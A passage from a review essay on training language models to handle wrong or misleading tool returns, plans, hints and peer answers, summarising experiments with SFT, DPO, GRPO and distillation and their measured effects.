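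The higher score could come from better medical content or from wording the specialists learned from the forum answers they were trained on. To test the filter, the researchers would have had to count the specialists' false statements and check which ones reached the user. They plan to run human evaluations.

A coordinator can also add errors of its own, so correct specialist reports don't guarantee a correct answer. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026) traced the errors in the final reports of three research systems to the agents that introduced them. The coordinator introduced 84.7% of the errors in AI-Q, 52.6% in MS-Agent and all of them in TrajectoryKit. Most of the coordinator's errors in AI-Q and MS-Agent involved citations, but 95% of those in TrajectoryKit were hallucinated (invented) content. These figures leave out any errors the coordinators caught, so they don't measure how well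 coordinators filter out errors either.

### A thousand examples with irrelevant passages

The main historical evidence for small training sets comes from search. *Making Retrieval-Augmented Language Models Robust to Irrelevant Context* (Yoran, Wolfson and colleagues, 2023) studied how Llama 2 with 13 billion parameters answered questions with a search result in its prompt. One question was who plays Jason on *General Hospital*. The search returned a passage about the actor Jason Gerhardt, known for playing Cooper Barrett. The model correctly answered Steve Burton without the passage, but got the answer wrong when the passage was included.

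Yoran and colleagues built their training set from questions with known answers. They paired each question with one of three passages, chosen with equal probability: the top search result, a low-ranked result (about ninth on average), or the top result for a different question. They trained the model to give the correct answer whichever passage it saw.

For Natural Questions, a collection of single-step questions, the researchers used 1,000 examples. Questions in 2WikiMQA and StrategyQA take several steps, and each step became its own example, so 500 questions from 2WikiMQA gave 1,539 examples and 414 from StrategyQA gave 1,584. A version of GPT-3 wrote the intermediate steps, and the researchers kept only those that passed a check on the answers. Each training run took at most three and a half hours on one graphics processor.

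They also trained one model on questions without passages and another on top results only. The table gives averages over the three collections, with 500 test questions from each.

| Average score | No passage | Top result | Low-ranked result | Passage for another question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 42.4 | 51.1 | 40.9 | 30.7 |
| Untrained, with entailment filter | – | 47.4 | 42.6 | 42.3 |
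| Trained without passages | 48.7 | 58.2 | 48.1 | 46.0 |
| Trained on top results | – | 60.7 | 50.1 | 45.3 |
| Trained on the mixture | – | 60.9 | 50.5 | 48.4 |

An unrelated passage did almost no harm to the model trained on the mixture. The model scored 48.4 with an unrelated passage, compared with 48.7 for the model that trained and answered without passages. When given the top result, it scored 12 points higher than that model. This is close to selective reliance, since the model used the top result and mostly ignored irrelevant text.

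But training without any passages had already raised the score from 30.7 to 46.0, partly because it made the model better at answering the questions, so most of the rise to 48.4 did not come from practice with bad passages. Compared with training on top results only, the mixture added 3.2 points when the passage was unrelated and 0.4 when it was low-ranked.

Low-ranked results are more realistic bad evidence than unrelated ones, since they are usually about the right topic. They are also more likely to supply a wrong answer. Before fine-tuning, the model answered some Natural Questions correctly without a passage but incorrectly with one. In these cases, the wrong answer appeared in the passage 77% of the time for low-ranked results and 37% for unrelated ones.

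The entailment filter is a separate model with 407 million parameters, and it leaves the main model unchanged. It judges whether a passage entails an answer, meaning that the answer follows from the passage. The system answers each question with and without the passage, and it uses the answer based on the passage only if the filter gives entailment a probability of at least 50%. For questions with several steps, the passages must support every step.

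The filter worked as well as training against unrelated passages, bringing the untrained model back to 42.3, nearly its score without passages. But it blocked more good evidence than training did. On 2WikiMQA, top results raised the untrained model's score from 32.0 to 53.1 without the filter but only to 39.0 with it, a loss of two-thirds of the gain. The researchers looked at 25 cases per collection in which the filter had found little support for a correct answer that the passage had helped to produce. In about half, the filter was wrong. In at least a third of the others, the answer did not follow directly from the passage, perhaps because the model had combined the passage with its own knowledge.

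The benefits of training were less clear on new kinds of question. Yoran and colleagues trained a model on a mix of questions from 2WikiMQA and StrategyQA and tested it on the 120 questions in Bamboogle. With top results, it scored 64.7, better than the other trained models, but the untrained model reached 68.9 with a suitable prompt. With unrelated passages, it scored 43.6, while the untrained model scored 47.4 with the filter. On 286 estimation problems, it did no better with passages than a model trained and tested without them. Both test sets are small, so these differences are uncertain.

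### From irrelevant text to plausible falsehoods

An irrelevant passage is much easier to reject than a plausible falsehood, just as "11" is easier to reject than Olaf Scholz. If the passage about Jason Gerhardt had named the wrong actor as Jason, the entailment filter would not have helped, because that passage would have fully supported the wrong answer.

In *Why So Gullible?*, Hong, Kim and colleagues (2023) replaced the correct answer in some retrieved documents with another name of the same type, such as Kobe Bryant for Michael Jordan. They then trained a detector inside a question-answering model called FiD, using labels that marked each document as altered or original. Such a label is a more direct training signal than an answer that omits something without saying so. They trained the detector on the training set of a standard question collection, not on a few examples.

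When a quarter of the documents were false, the trained detector had a precision of 95.8% and a recall of 64.8%. GPT-3.5, which was prompted but not trained to find the false documents, had a precision of 32.3% and a recall of 51.0%. By the arithmetic above, the detector rejected about 1% of the true documents, and GPT-3.5 rejected about 36%.

The detector raised FiD's accuracy from 40.0% to 45.6% when a quarter of the documents were false, and barely changed it when all were true (63.2% with the detector, 63.3% without). Hong and colleagues also put the detector's verdicts into GPT-3.5's prompt, which raised that model's accuracy from 37.8% to 41.6%. But when 35% of the documents were false, GPT-3.5 scored 28.6% with the verdicts, lower than the 36.8% it would have scored from memory. The detector had missed about a third of the false documents, and GPT-3.5 still relied on them.

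Some of the altered documents were also easy to spot. One replaced Roy Raymond, the founder of Victoria's Secret, with Patrick Denham but still mentioned "his wife Gaye Raymond", so even a reader who didn't know the founder's name would have reason to be suspicious. In a sample, 27.5% of the altered documents had this kind of mismatch. Hong and colleagues therefore had GPT-4 write more natural falsehoods. A detector trained on similar falsehoods from GPT-3.5 did about as well on these, with 96.6% precision and 63.1% recall. A detector had to be trained on both name swaps and rewritten text to handle both.

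*InFi-Check* (2026) found a similar limit when it trained the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 to check text for errors. With labels that said only "error" or "no error", the model improved greatly on the benchmark built for the project but got worse on most others. Labels that named the type of error worked considerably better. A developer who wants a coordinator to remove errors it wasn't trained on should probably label what is wrong with each statement and test the coordinator on kinds of error missing from the training set.

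### A habit of checking and the knowledge to check with

Fine-tuning on a small set of examples can help a lot when a model has the knowledge to catch an error but doesn't use it, as Chen and colleagues found with routine tasks.

Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Unraveling Misinformation Propagation in LLM Reasoning*, fine-tuned GPT-4o mini to correct false equations in mathematics questions. The equations were plausible and came from the user, not from a tool. When they were added to questions the model had previously solved, it scored 85.6%. An instruction to correct errors, with worked examples, raised this to 88.2%. Fine-tuning on 1,054 examples, in which the first step of each answer corrected the false equation, raised it to 95.7%.

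The model could already solve these questions, so most of this gain must come from using that ability at the right moment. The training may also have taught it to correct too readily. The fine-tuned model attempted a correction every time, and 80.4% of its corrections were factual. Every training answer contained a correction. Feng and colleagues included no correct equations in this test, so the results can't show whether the model would leave those alone.

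A thousand examples can't supply the facts needed to judge every new claim. The warfarin example might teach a model about vitamin K, but not whether a claim about another drug is true. If a third of the statements in the training set are false and the model can't tell which, it gets the lowest loss by giving each statement a one-third probability of deletion. Sampling from those probabilities removes a third of the true statements along with a third of the false ones, while always choosing the more likely option removes nothing.

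In practice, a model tends to learn any feature that separates the two groups in training, such as an unusual style or an unreliable specialist, and that feature may be useless elsewhere. Later training may not remove what the model learned. *Reinforced Visual Perception with Tools* reports that patterns from human-designed demonstrations persisted after reinforcement learning began.

Yoran and colleagues dropped single-step questions that GPT-3 could not answer from the training data, to avoid teaching the smaller model to make up answers. They note that Llama 2 may not have been able to answer all the remaining questions either. Their results also show that the facts a model has already learned limit how well it can score. On Natural Questions with unrelated passages, their trained 13-billion-parameter model scored 33.8, almost exactly what it could score without passages. A 70-billion-parameter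 Llama 2 without this training scored 38.2 with the entailment filter, because it had already learned more of the answers.

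## Training models to override misleading instructions

Feng and colleagues never tested whether their fine-tuned model would leave correct equations alone. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran a comparable test in *Thinking Outside the Box*. They trained models to solve problems despite a misleading step-by-step plan, then tested them with good plans as well.

A tool return reports a fact or a result, while a plan tells the model what to do. Because developers train models to follow instructions, some of the harm from a bad plan may come from obedience rather than misplaced trust. The experiment is still relevant to tool returns because the training problem is the same. In both cases, the model receives outside text that may be wrong, can often do the task without it, and should reject it only when it is wrong. Wang and colleagues also tested the trained models on other agents' answers and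 on stored memories, which are more like tool returns.

### Five versions of each task

Their benchmark, Box²-Bench, presents each task in five ways: with no plan, a good plan, a bad plan, a partial plan or a mixed plan. A partial plan gives the first few good steps and then stops. A mixed plan starts with the same good steps but continues with misleading ones. Four scores follow from these conditions:

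- **Use of good plans:** the score with a good plan minus the score with no plan.
- **Robustness to bad plans:** the score with a bad plan minus the score with no plan.
- **Recovery when guidance stops:** partial minus good.
- **Recovery when guidance turns bad:** mixed minus partial.

A language model wrote the plans from each task's public description. For the tests of leading models, another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, reviewed the plans. In those tests, the first four steps of a bad plan were usually vague but harmless, the fifth contained a plausible mistake, and the last three built on that mistake.

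One problem was to find how many rearrangements of six numbers have an order that divides 6. (The order is how many times you must repeat a rearrangement to return every number to its starting place.) The mixed plan began correctly but required the order to equal 6, which leaves out orders 1, 2 and 3 and changes the answer from 396 to 240. In the attempt Wang and colleagues describe, the untrained model identified the inconsistency but followed the plan anyway.

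### Leading models with good and bad plans

Wang and colleagues tested Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Z.ai's GLM 5.2 on four kinds of task. In each cell below, the first number is how much a good plan changed the model's score compared with no plan, and the second is how much a bad plan changed it.

| Good plan / bad plan (points) | Gemini 3.7 Flash | DeepSeek V4 Flash | GLM 5.2 |
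|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | +6.7 / −43.3 | +3.3 / −10.0 | 0.0 / −40.0 |
| Programming | −6.7 / −10.0 | +10.0 / −13.3 | 0.0 / −3.3 |
| Web research | 0.0 / −10.0 | +3.3 / −10.0 | +3.3 / −3.3 |
| Tool use | +5.9 / −8.8 | +13.7 / −12.0 | +16.8 / −2.3 |

Bad plans lowered performance in all twelve pairs of model and task, while good plans raised it in eight. Each pair covers only 30 tasks, so a 3.3-point change in the first three rows is a difference of one task. The smallest drops are weak evidence on their own, but it is unlikely that all twelve pairs dropped by chance.

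The share of bad plans above which a model would do better without plans varied widely. By the break-even formula applied earlier to misleading evidence, it is about 13% for Gemini in mathematics and about 88% for GLM 5.2 in tool use.

Models scored lower with mixed plans than with partial plans in ten of the twelve pairs, so they often kept following a plan after it went wrong. In tool use, however, all three models scored higher with a mixed plan than with no plan.

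Fu, Qiu and colleagues (2026) also found in *Beyond Blind Following* that flawed guidance can be better or worse than none. GPT-4.1 mini reached its destination in a simulated village 85% of the time with perfect directions, 72% with incorrect ones and 30% with none. In a dungeon game, it won 70% of the time with a perfect guide, 12% with an incorrect one and 16% with none. The incorrect directions included detours and wrong step counts, which an agent can often correct along the way. The incorrect game guides contained invalid weapon recipes, which are probably harder to recover from.

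Larger models were no better at withstanding bad plans in Wang and colleagues' tests of open Qwen models. In WebShop, a simulated online shop where an agent must buy an item that fits a description, bad plans lowered the 4-billion-parameter model's score by 5.6 points, the 9-billion model's by 9.8 and the 27-billion model's by 11.4. The larger models also scored higher without a plan, so their scores had further to fall.

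### Correct solutions paired with misleading plans

Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on mathematics and Qwen3.5-9B on WebShop. They started with 2,060 mathematics problems, had a larger model, Qwen3-8B, attempt each one sixteen times, and kept the solutions with correct final answers. Another model used these solutions to write a good and a bad five-step plan for each problem, and the researchers discarded any pair that revealed the answer.

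Each training input combined a problem with its bad plan, and the target was one of the correct solutions. Problems with several correct solutions produced several examples, for a total of 2,555 examples. Training did not use the good plans.

In WebShop, each step of a successful purchase became a separate training example. The input contained the shopping request, the bad plan, the events so far and the available actions, and the target was the next correct action. The 2,023 purchases produced 8,203 examples. Both sets are too large to count as few-shot fine-tuning.

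The training used the ordinary SFT loss from the warfarin example.

### What supervised fine-tuning gained and lost

Wang and colleagues tested the mathematics model on the 30 problems of AIME 2026, an American school competition, and took the majority answer from eight attempts at each. They tested the shopping model once on each of 500 new tasks. The table includes a later stage of reinforcement learning (RL).

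| Correct (%) | No plan | Good plan | Bad plan | Partial plan | Mixed plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME, untrained | 66.7 | 80.0 | 46.7 | 81.1 | 66.7 |
| AIME, SFT | 73.3 | 70.0 | 66.7 | 74.4 | 70.0 |
| AIME, SFT and RL | 73.3 | 80.0 | 56.7 | 73.3 | 74.4 |
| WebShop, untrained | 25.2 | 35.6 | 15.4 | 32.7 | 32.6 |
| WebShop, SFT | 30.8 | 33.6 | 30.2 | 32.7 | 31.9 |
| WebShop, SFT and RL | 32.0 | 34.8 | 30.8 | 33.7 | 33.1 |

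Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) cut the penalty for a bad plan from 20.0 to 6.7 points on AIME and from 9.8 to 0.6 points on WebShop. But it also reduced the benefit of a good plan on WebShop from 10.4 to 2.8 points. On AIME, a good plan raised the score by 13.3 points before SFT and lowered it by 3.3 points afterward.

These differences partly reflect better performance without a plan. On WebShop, the benefit of a good plan shrank by 7.6 points because the score without a plan rose by 5.6 points and the score with a good plan fell by 2.0. That fall amounts to ten tasks in 500, which could be chance. On AIME, the score with a good plan fell by 10 points.

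If a developer has to supply plans of uncertain quality, whether SFT helps depends on how many of them are bad. On WebShop, SFT lowered the score by 2.0 points with good plans and raised it by 14.8 with bad ones, so it would raise the average score if more than about 12% of plans were bad. On AIME, it lowered the score by 10 points with good plans and raised it by 20 with bad ones, so more than a third of the plans would have to be bad.

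AIME has 30 problems, so each is worth 3.3 points. The untrained model solved 20 problems with no plan, 24 with a good plan and 14 with a bad plan. After SFT, the model solved 22 with no plan, 21 with a good plan and 20 with a bad plan. The SFT model therefore solved one fewer problem with a good plan than with none, which could be luck. The rise from 14 to 20 with bad plans is less likely to be.

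Some of that rise may come from the model getting better at mathematics. The target solutions came from Qwen3-8B, which scored 76.7% on AIME without a plan, 10 points above Qwen3-4B before this training. Wang and colleagues did not train a comparison model on the same solutions with the plans removed. In Yoran and colleagues' experiment with irrelevant passages, a comparison model of this kind showed most of the improvement.

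### Why bad plans alone are not enough

The loss in this training depends only on what the model does when the plan is bad, so two models that behave identically with bad plans get the same loss even if they handle good plans differently.

Suppose two models each give the correct solution a probability of 0.6 when the plan is bad. One judges plans and follows the good ones, which raises its probability to 0.9 when the plan is good. The other ignores every plan and stays at 0.6. The training set contains only bad plans, so both models have a loss of −ln(0.6), or 0.51. Their losses would still be equal if more examples with bad plans were added.

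Depending on how it generalises, the training could teach the model either to judge plans or to ignore them. Ignoring them is simpler because it doesn't require telling good plans from bad ones. The SFT model's AIME results (22, 21 and 20 problems solved) are close to what a model that ignored plans would achieve. On WebShop, however, good plans still helped slightly.

Wang and colleagues make this argument themselves and say that any continued use of good plans has to come from generalisation. The same argument applies to a model trained only on corrupted tool returns.

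### Rewarding the right answer

Wang and colleagues next trained the SFT models with reinforcement learning, again using only bad plans. In mathematics, the reward was 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one. In WebShop, it was the shop's score for the purchase, from 0 to 1. Neither reward depended on whether the model had followed the plan.

The method was GRPO, as in Yang and colleagues' study. If attempt *i* in a group of attempts at the same task earns reward *R*ᵢ, its group-relative advantage is

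*Â*ᵢ = (*R*ᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

If two of eight attempts at a problem are correct, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct attempt has an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Training makes the correct attempts more likely and the wrong ones less likely. If six of the eight were correct, the advantages would be +0.58 and −1.73, so a correct attempt has a larger advantage when correct attempts are rare. A clipping rule limits how much one round of training can change the probability of each token.

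If all attempts at a task earn the same reward, the model learns nothing from comparing them. Wang and colleagues therefore kept only tasks on which the SFT model's results varied. This left 111 mathematics problems and 139 WebShop tasks for training.

On AIME, reinforcement learning brought the score with good plans back up from 70.0% to 80.0% but lowered the score with bad plans from 66.7% to 56.7%. The penalty for a bad plan rose from 6.7 points to 16.7, close to the original 20.0. On WebShop, scores rose by 1.2 points with good plans and 0.6 with bad ones.

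Wang and colleagues interpret the AIME result as a recalibration: SFT teaches the model that it may override a plan, and reinforcement learning makes it responsive to good plans again. But a model that ignored every plan could still earn the full reward, so the reward gave it no reason to use good ones. Oddly, the score with bad plans fell, even though the training used only bad plans. Each change amounts to three problems. If only three problems changed in each case, all three would move in the same direction by chance one time in four.

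The results for mixed plans are similarly hard to interpret. On AIME, the model scored 14.4 points lower with mixed plans than with partial plans before training, and 1.1 points higher after both stages. Wang and colleagues present this as better recovery when a plan turns bad, but about half of the change came from a higher score with mixed plans (up 7.7 points) and half from a lower score with partial plans (down 7.8). On the rearrangement problem with the mixed plan, the untrained model was right in 1 of 16 attempts, the SFT model in 8 and the final model in all 16, but the researchers chose this problem as an illustration.

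They also tried a reward that measured improvement over the same model's average without a plan. The results were similar, at 80.0% on AIME with good plans and 60.0% with bad ones. This is unsurprising, because subtracting the same number from every attempt's reward doesn't change how the attempts rank.

### Other agents' answers and stored memories

Wang and colleagues tested whether the training carried over to other kinds of information by putting copies of the mathematics model in groups of four that could share answers. Each group worked on the 30 AIME problems, with five rounds per problem. They counted repairs, where an agent changed a wrong answer to a right one under a peer's influence, and corruptions, where it did the reverse.

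| 150 rounds | Rounds solved | Repairs | Corruptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 18.0% | 2 | 2 |
| SFT | 22.7% | 11 | 1 |
| SFT and RL | 18.7% | 5 | 3 |

The SFT model made eleven repairs and one corruption, which is encouraging because a model that ignored its peers would have made neither. But twelve events is a small sample, and the rounds were not independent because agents kept their memories across the five rounds on a problem. Improved mathematical ability could also explain some of the repairs. After reinforcement learning, the group solved 28 rounds, compared with 27 before any training.

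The memory test is closer to the problem of wrong tool returns. The WebShop model answered 30 questions about a stored archive, three times each. It received no memory note, a reliable note that contained the answer, or a corrupted note with one decisive detail changed. It could always search the archive. Each cell gives the percentage of correct answers, then the percentage of runs in which the model searched.

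| Correct / searched (%) | No note | Reliable note | Corrupted note |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 21.1 / 100 | 95.6 / 72.2 | 10.0 / 65.6 |
| SFT | 28.9 / 100 | 92.2 / 72.2 | 14.4 / 72.2 |
| SFT and RL | 25.6 / 100 | 94.4 / 66.7 | 13.3 / 74.4 |

After training on bad plans, the model still used reliable notes almost as well as before, but it was little better at resisting corrupted ones. With corrupted notes, SFT raised the number of correct answers from 9 to 13 in 90 runs, and the model still did only half as well as with no note.

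Searching more often was not enough to solve this. With corrupted notes, every correct answer came from a run that searched the archive, but the SFT model searched in 65 runs and was right in only 13 of them. The answer was hard to find even without a misleading note, as the first column shows. The final model searched more often with corrupted notes than with reliable ones, while the untrained model did the opposite. This is some evidence that the final model had become more selective about what to check.

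### Adding correct information to the training set

One remedy is to train on both good and bad information. Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024) tried this in *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion*, using debates about trivia questions. Before training, Llama 3.1 70B accepted a partner's correct answer 61.5% of the time and kept its own correct answer against a wrong one 54.5% of the time. Training it only to resist cut its acceptance of correct answers to 13.7% and didn't make it better at keeping its own, partly because some training runs produced a model that refused to answer. Training it on an equal mix of resisting and accepting raised the rates to 68.7% for accepting correct answers and 80.4% for keeping its own.

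Sun, Chow and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization*, made the same comparison with hints added to 1,000 questions. Each hint, such as a lecture note or a search snippet, supported the right answer, supported a wrong one or was irrelevant. They trained some models with DPO, the preference training described earlier, using only misleading hints. They trained others with either SFT or DPO on an equal mix of questions with misleading hints, correct hints, irrelevant hints and no hints.

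| Correct with no hint / misleading hint / correct hint (%) | Llama 3.2 3B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 69.5 / 54.4 / 78.5 | 94.5 / 62.5 / 98.1 |
| DPO, misleading hints only | 70.9 / 63.3 / 56.4 | 91.7 / 80.5 / 95.4 |
| SFT, equal mix | 67.5 / 61.7 / 73.5 | 93.4 / 81.0 / 96.7 |
| DPO, equal mix | 72.0 / 63.1 / 80.0 | 95.0 / 80.7 / 98.1 |

After training on misleading hints only, Llama scored 14.5 points lower with a correct hint than with none. A model that ignored hints would have scored the same in both cases, so Llama seems to have learned to avoid whatever answer a hint supported. Qwen's score fell much less. Balanced DPO kept the benefit of correct hints in both models, while balanced SFT lost some of it, especially in Llama. Each result comes from a single training run.

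Including correct suggestions in the training data helps only if the training targets favour using them. Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026), in *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*, studied four methods that train a model to respond the same way with and without a suggestion such as "I believe the answer is B". Of their 1,213 training suggestions, 239 were correct. But training moved the model's responses closer to those it gave without the suggestion, so ignoring suggestions remained the best policy. Correct suggestions lost about as much influence as wrong ones under all four methods.

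Gupta and colleagues made one method's targets depend on whether the suggestion was correct, which mostly weakened the training's effect. A bare suggestion gives no sign of whether it is reliable, so a model can judge it only by what it already knows about the question.

In *Resist, Update, Reject*, Yang and Yeung (2026) supplied such a sign by having a source contradict the model and state its own accuracy. The model was supposed to switch answers only if that accuracy exceeded its confidence in its original answer, much like the rule *r* > *a* for tools. For example, a source that was right 75% of the time should change an answer held with 70% confidence but not one held with 80%.

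When the training labels ignored reliability, giving more weight to examples of accepting a source only made Qwen2.5-7B accept more sources, whether or not they were reliable. Its acceptance of reliable sources rose from 0% to 97%, while its rejection of useless ones fell from 85% to 0%. With examples that covered many combinations of reliability and confidence, DPO raised the share of correct decisions from 64% to about 85%. SFT on the same target answers lowered it to 50%, so balanced examples don't guarantee that SFT will teach a model when to accept a source and when to reject it.

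Even the DPO model relied on what the source claimed about itself. When an independent audit contradicted that claim, the model followed the audit only 25% of the time, down from 46% before training.

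## Standard training methods on corrupted search results

The balanced training sets that worked best in those experiments contained hints, debates or claims about accuracy, but no results from searches the model had run. Yang and colleagues came closer to testing that case by training models on complete search sessions, some with corrupted results. They measured adoption on the 418 questions from their main search test.

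They tried four methods on Qwen3-30B, GPT-OSS-20B and Gemma-4-31B, and a fifth on the smaller Gemma-4-12B. In the first four, they kept the original weights fixed and trained a low-rank adapter, a small set of added weights that adjusts the model's attention layers. Each method started from the original model.

### How each method treats one wrong result

Suppose a model searches for the name of the German chancellor, and every result names Olaf Scholz instead of his successor, Friedrich Merz.

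The simplest method, supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on clean runs, contains no corrupted search results. It used 194 sessions in which Qwen3-30B had received correct results and answered correctly, so the model practises reading "Merz" and answering "Merz". The loss covers only the text the model wrote, including its search queries and answers.

SFT with resistance adds 64 sessions in which Qwen3-30B received a corrupted result and still gave the right answer. For example, the corrupted result names Scholz and the target answer is Merz. These sessions make up a quarter of the 258 training examples. The model trained on the full set twice, in about 65 updates of eight examples each.

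Direct preference optimization (DPO) used 327 pairs of responses to corrupted results. In this example, "Merz" is the better response, *y*₊, and "Scholz" the worse one, *y*₋. Let *x* be everything up to and including the search result, *p* the probability under the model in training and *p*₀ the probability under the original model. The loss is

*L* = −log *σ*( *β* [ log( *p*(*y*₊ | *x*) / *p*₀(*y*₊ | *x*) ) − log( *p*(*y*₋ | *x*) / *p*₀(*y*₋ | *x*) ) ] )

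where *σ*(*z*) = 1 / (1 + e^−*z*). A smaller *β* lets the model move further from the original, and Yang and colleagues set it to 0.1.

If the original model gives Merz a probability of 20% and Scholz 70%, the DPO loss starts at 0.69. Moving Merz to 40% and Scholz to 50% lowers the loss to 0.64. Moving Merz to 15% and Scholz to 20% lowers it almost as much, to 0.65, although Merz has become less likely and most of the probability has gone to other answers. DPO can therefore make a model less likely to answer Scholz without making it more likely to answer Merz.

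GRPO training used 452 questions, each shown once with clean search results and once with corrupted ones. The model wrote four answers to each prompt and received a reward for each correct one. If one answer correctly says Merz and three say Scholz, the group-relative advantage described earlier makes Merz more likely. If all four answers are wrong, the model learns nothing from them, which would happen about 66% of the time for a model with a 10% chance of saying Merz.

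The corrupted search results for GRPO were split evenly among four kinds. Three kinds gave a wrong answer that was plausible, unrelated or invented. The fourth mixed one wrong result with four right ones, and was the only kind that gave the model any evidence for the right answer.

The fifth method, on-policy distillation, uses a second model as a teacher. The student writes its own answer after a search result, and training compares the probabilities the two models give to each token *y*:

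log *p*_teacher(*y*) − log *p*_student(*y*)

If the student gives "Scholz" 70% and the teacher gives it 20%, the difference in log-probability is −1.25, and training makes "Scholz" less likely. If the teacher follows the search result and gives "Scholz" 90%, the difference is +0.25, and training strengthens the error. Yang and colleagues made this comparison for every possible next token and added a term that limits how far the student's probabilities move.

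### Examples of resistance did not reliably reduce adoption

SFT with resistance lowered the adoption rate in one model and raised it in the other two. The counts below are calculated from each model's rates and the number of questions on which it received the wrong value.

| SFT with resistance | Adoption before (%) | Adoption after (%) | Adopted / seen, before | Adopted / seen, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
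| Qwen3-30B | 83.1 | 78.6 | 305 / 367 | 302 / 384 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 68.8 | 78.6 | 274 / 398 | 308 / 392 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 67.2 | 71.6 | 234 / 348 | 260 / 363 |

Qwen gave the wrong value on 302 questions instead of 305, so it barely improved in absolute terms. Its rate fell mainly because the number of questions on which it saw the wrong value rose by 17. The training also lowered all three models' accuracy when the search results were clean.

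Each result comes from a single run. If we treat the runs before and after training as independent samples, the 95% range for the change is about −10 to +1 points for Qwen, +4 to +16 for GPT-OSS-20B and −2 to +11 for Gemma. On this rough calculation, only the rise in GPT-OSS-20B is clearly larger than chance would explain, though comparing the same questions before and after training would probably narrow the ranges.

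DPO lowered adoption in all three models, by at most 4.7 points. These reductions are easier to interpret than the SFT results because the number of questions on which each model saw the wrong value changed by no more than three. That small change makes sense, since DPO trained only on what the model wrote after a result, whereas SFT also trained on the search queries.

The largest reduction reported for SFT came from training on clean runs alone, which lowered Gemma-4-31B's adoption rate by 6.1 points. But Gemma also encountered the wrong value on 28 more questions after training, so the number of adoptions fell only from 234 to about 230. Yang and colleagues describe the gains from post-training as limited overall. They treat Qwen's GRPO result as only descriptive because the trained and untrained models ran with different settings for handling long contexts.

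### Why some baselines differ from the main results

The untrained models' adoption rates in this test differ from those in the main results. Qwen3-30B and Gemma-4-31B are each 1.2 points higher, at 83.1% and 67.2%, but GPT-OSS-20B is 12.6 points lower, at 68.8% compared with 81.4%. That 12.6-point gap is larger than any change from training in the table above.

The main test combined three runs per question, while the training test used one run with saved search results and no network access. The saved results alone probably don't explain the gap, because GPT-OSS-20B adopted 78% to 83% of wrong values in another test that used them. The results in that test carried source or reliability labels, but the model wasn't told to consider them. A difference in the software set-up seems a more likely explanation for the gap.

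Yang and colleagues estimated uncertainty by resampling the questions, which doesn't account for variation between repeated runs or differences in set-up. Even a clear statistical result might therefore not hold in another run or set-up. After training, GPT-OSS-20B's adoption rate was still lower than in the main test.

### Override rates and the code executor

An earlier version of Yang and colleagues' paper also gives override rates and code results for Qwen3-30B. It describes the same training sets, but its adoption rates are lower, probably because they also include questions on which the model hadn't seen the wrong value.

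| Qwen3-30B (%) | Clean accuracy, search | Adoption, search | Override, search | Adoption, code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 92.8 | 74.2 | 61.8 | 35.3 |
| SFT, clean runs | 91.6 | 76.6 | 71.1 | 39.7 |
| SFT with resistance | 90.7 | 73.1 | 63.2 | 36.7 |
| DPO | 91.1 | 69.1 | 54.0 | 35.3 |

The paired estimates, which compare each trained model with the untrained one on the same questions, support a modest benefit from DPO in search. DPO changed adoption by −5.1 points (95% interval −9.2 to −1.0) and the override rate by −7.8 points (−15.6 to +0.2). SFT with resistance changed adoption by −1.0 points (−4.6 to +2.5), which is consistent with no effect.

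Clean accuracy fell by 1.2 to 2.1 points with the three methods, though all three intervals include zero. If DPO's estimates are accurate and every avoided adoption became a right answer, the training would raise overall accuracy when more than about 25% of search results were wrong. The improvement still did not extend to code, where DPO left adoption unchanged.

Training on clean runs raised Qwen's override rate by 9.3 points (+3.0 to +16.1). This fits the conjecture that models learn to trust tools because tool results nearly always help during training. But the same training slightly lowered Gemma's adoption, so it does not make every model more trusting.

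### Distillation made the model see fewer search results

Yang and colleagues distilled three versions of Gemma-4-12B, varying the share of training examples with corrupted results. The first two used the same 539 clean examples plus 60 or 180 corrupted ones, and the third used 1,200 examples, 80% of them corrupted.

| Gemma-4-12B | Clean accuracy (%) | Adoption (%) | Questions with wrong value seen, of 418 |
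|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 93.1 | 79.1 | 359 |
| 10% corrupted | 71.8 | 80.6 | 175 |
| 25% corrupted | 73.0 | 82.2 | 180 |
| 80% corrupted | 58.6 | 81.3 | 91 |

The distilled models adopted the wrong value slightly more often when it appeared in their search results, but it appeared much less often. The last version gave the planted answer on about 74 questions, compared with 284 before training, so a developer who counted only those answers would think the training had worked.

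Clean accuracy fell about as much as we would expect if the models had mostly stopped searching. Without a tool, Gemma-4-12B answered 45.5% of the questions correctly in the main test. If the last version searched about a quarter as often as the untrained model (91 / 359), and scored 93.1% when it searched and 45.5% when it did not, it would score about 58% overall, close to the actual 58.6%. The same calculation gives about 69% for the other two versions, a little below their actual scores.

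The student trained only on answers it wrote after a search result, so the training did not directly target the decision to search. None of the three versions used clean results alone, so it is also unclear whether the corrupted examples or the distillation itself caused the loss.

*SOAR* (2026) reports a similar drawback in reinforcement learning. When the researchers replaced some correct evidence in the training data with misleading text, the scores of two standard kinds of search agent fell by an average of 0.038 on a scale from 0 to 1. One of them, Search-R1, learns to use a search engine from rewards for correct answers. Its rate of fabricating evidence rose from 16.1% to 18.2%, which the researchers attribute to distrust of outside sources. The agents could answer the affected questions from memory, so training rewarded them for relying on it. The paper's own method lost 0.019 points,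 and its fabrication rate rose by only 0.33 percentage points.

Another approach is to train how an agent chooses its searches. *EchoSpec* (2026) does this because repeated claims, or "echoes", can override good evidence and make an agent stop searching early. This happened in a test with 1,114 questions, even though the good evidence was always available. The agents included a Search-R1 model with 7 billion parameters, so ordinary search training, which rewards correct answers, had not prevented the problem.

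### Possible reasons for the weak results

Yang and colleagues did not run experiments to find out why the training helped so little, so the explanations below are hypotheses.

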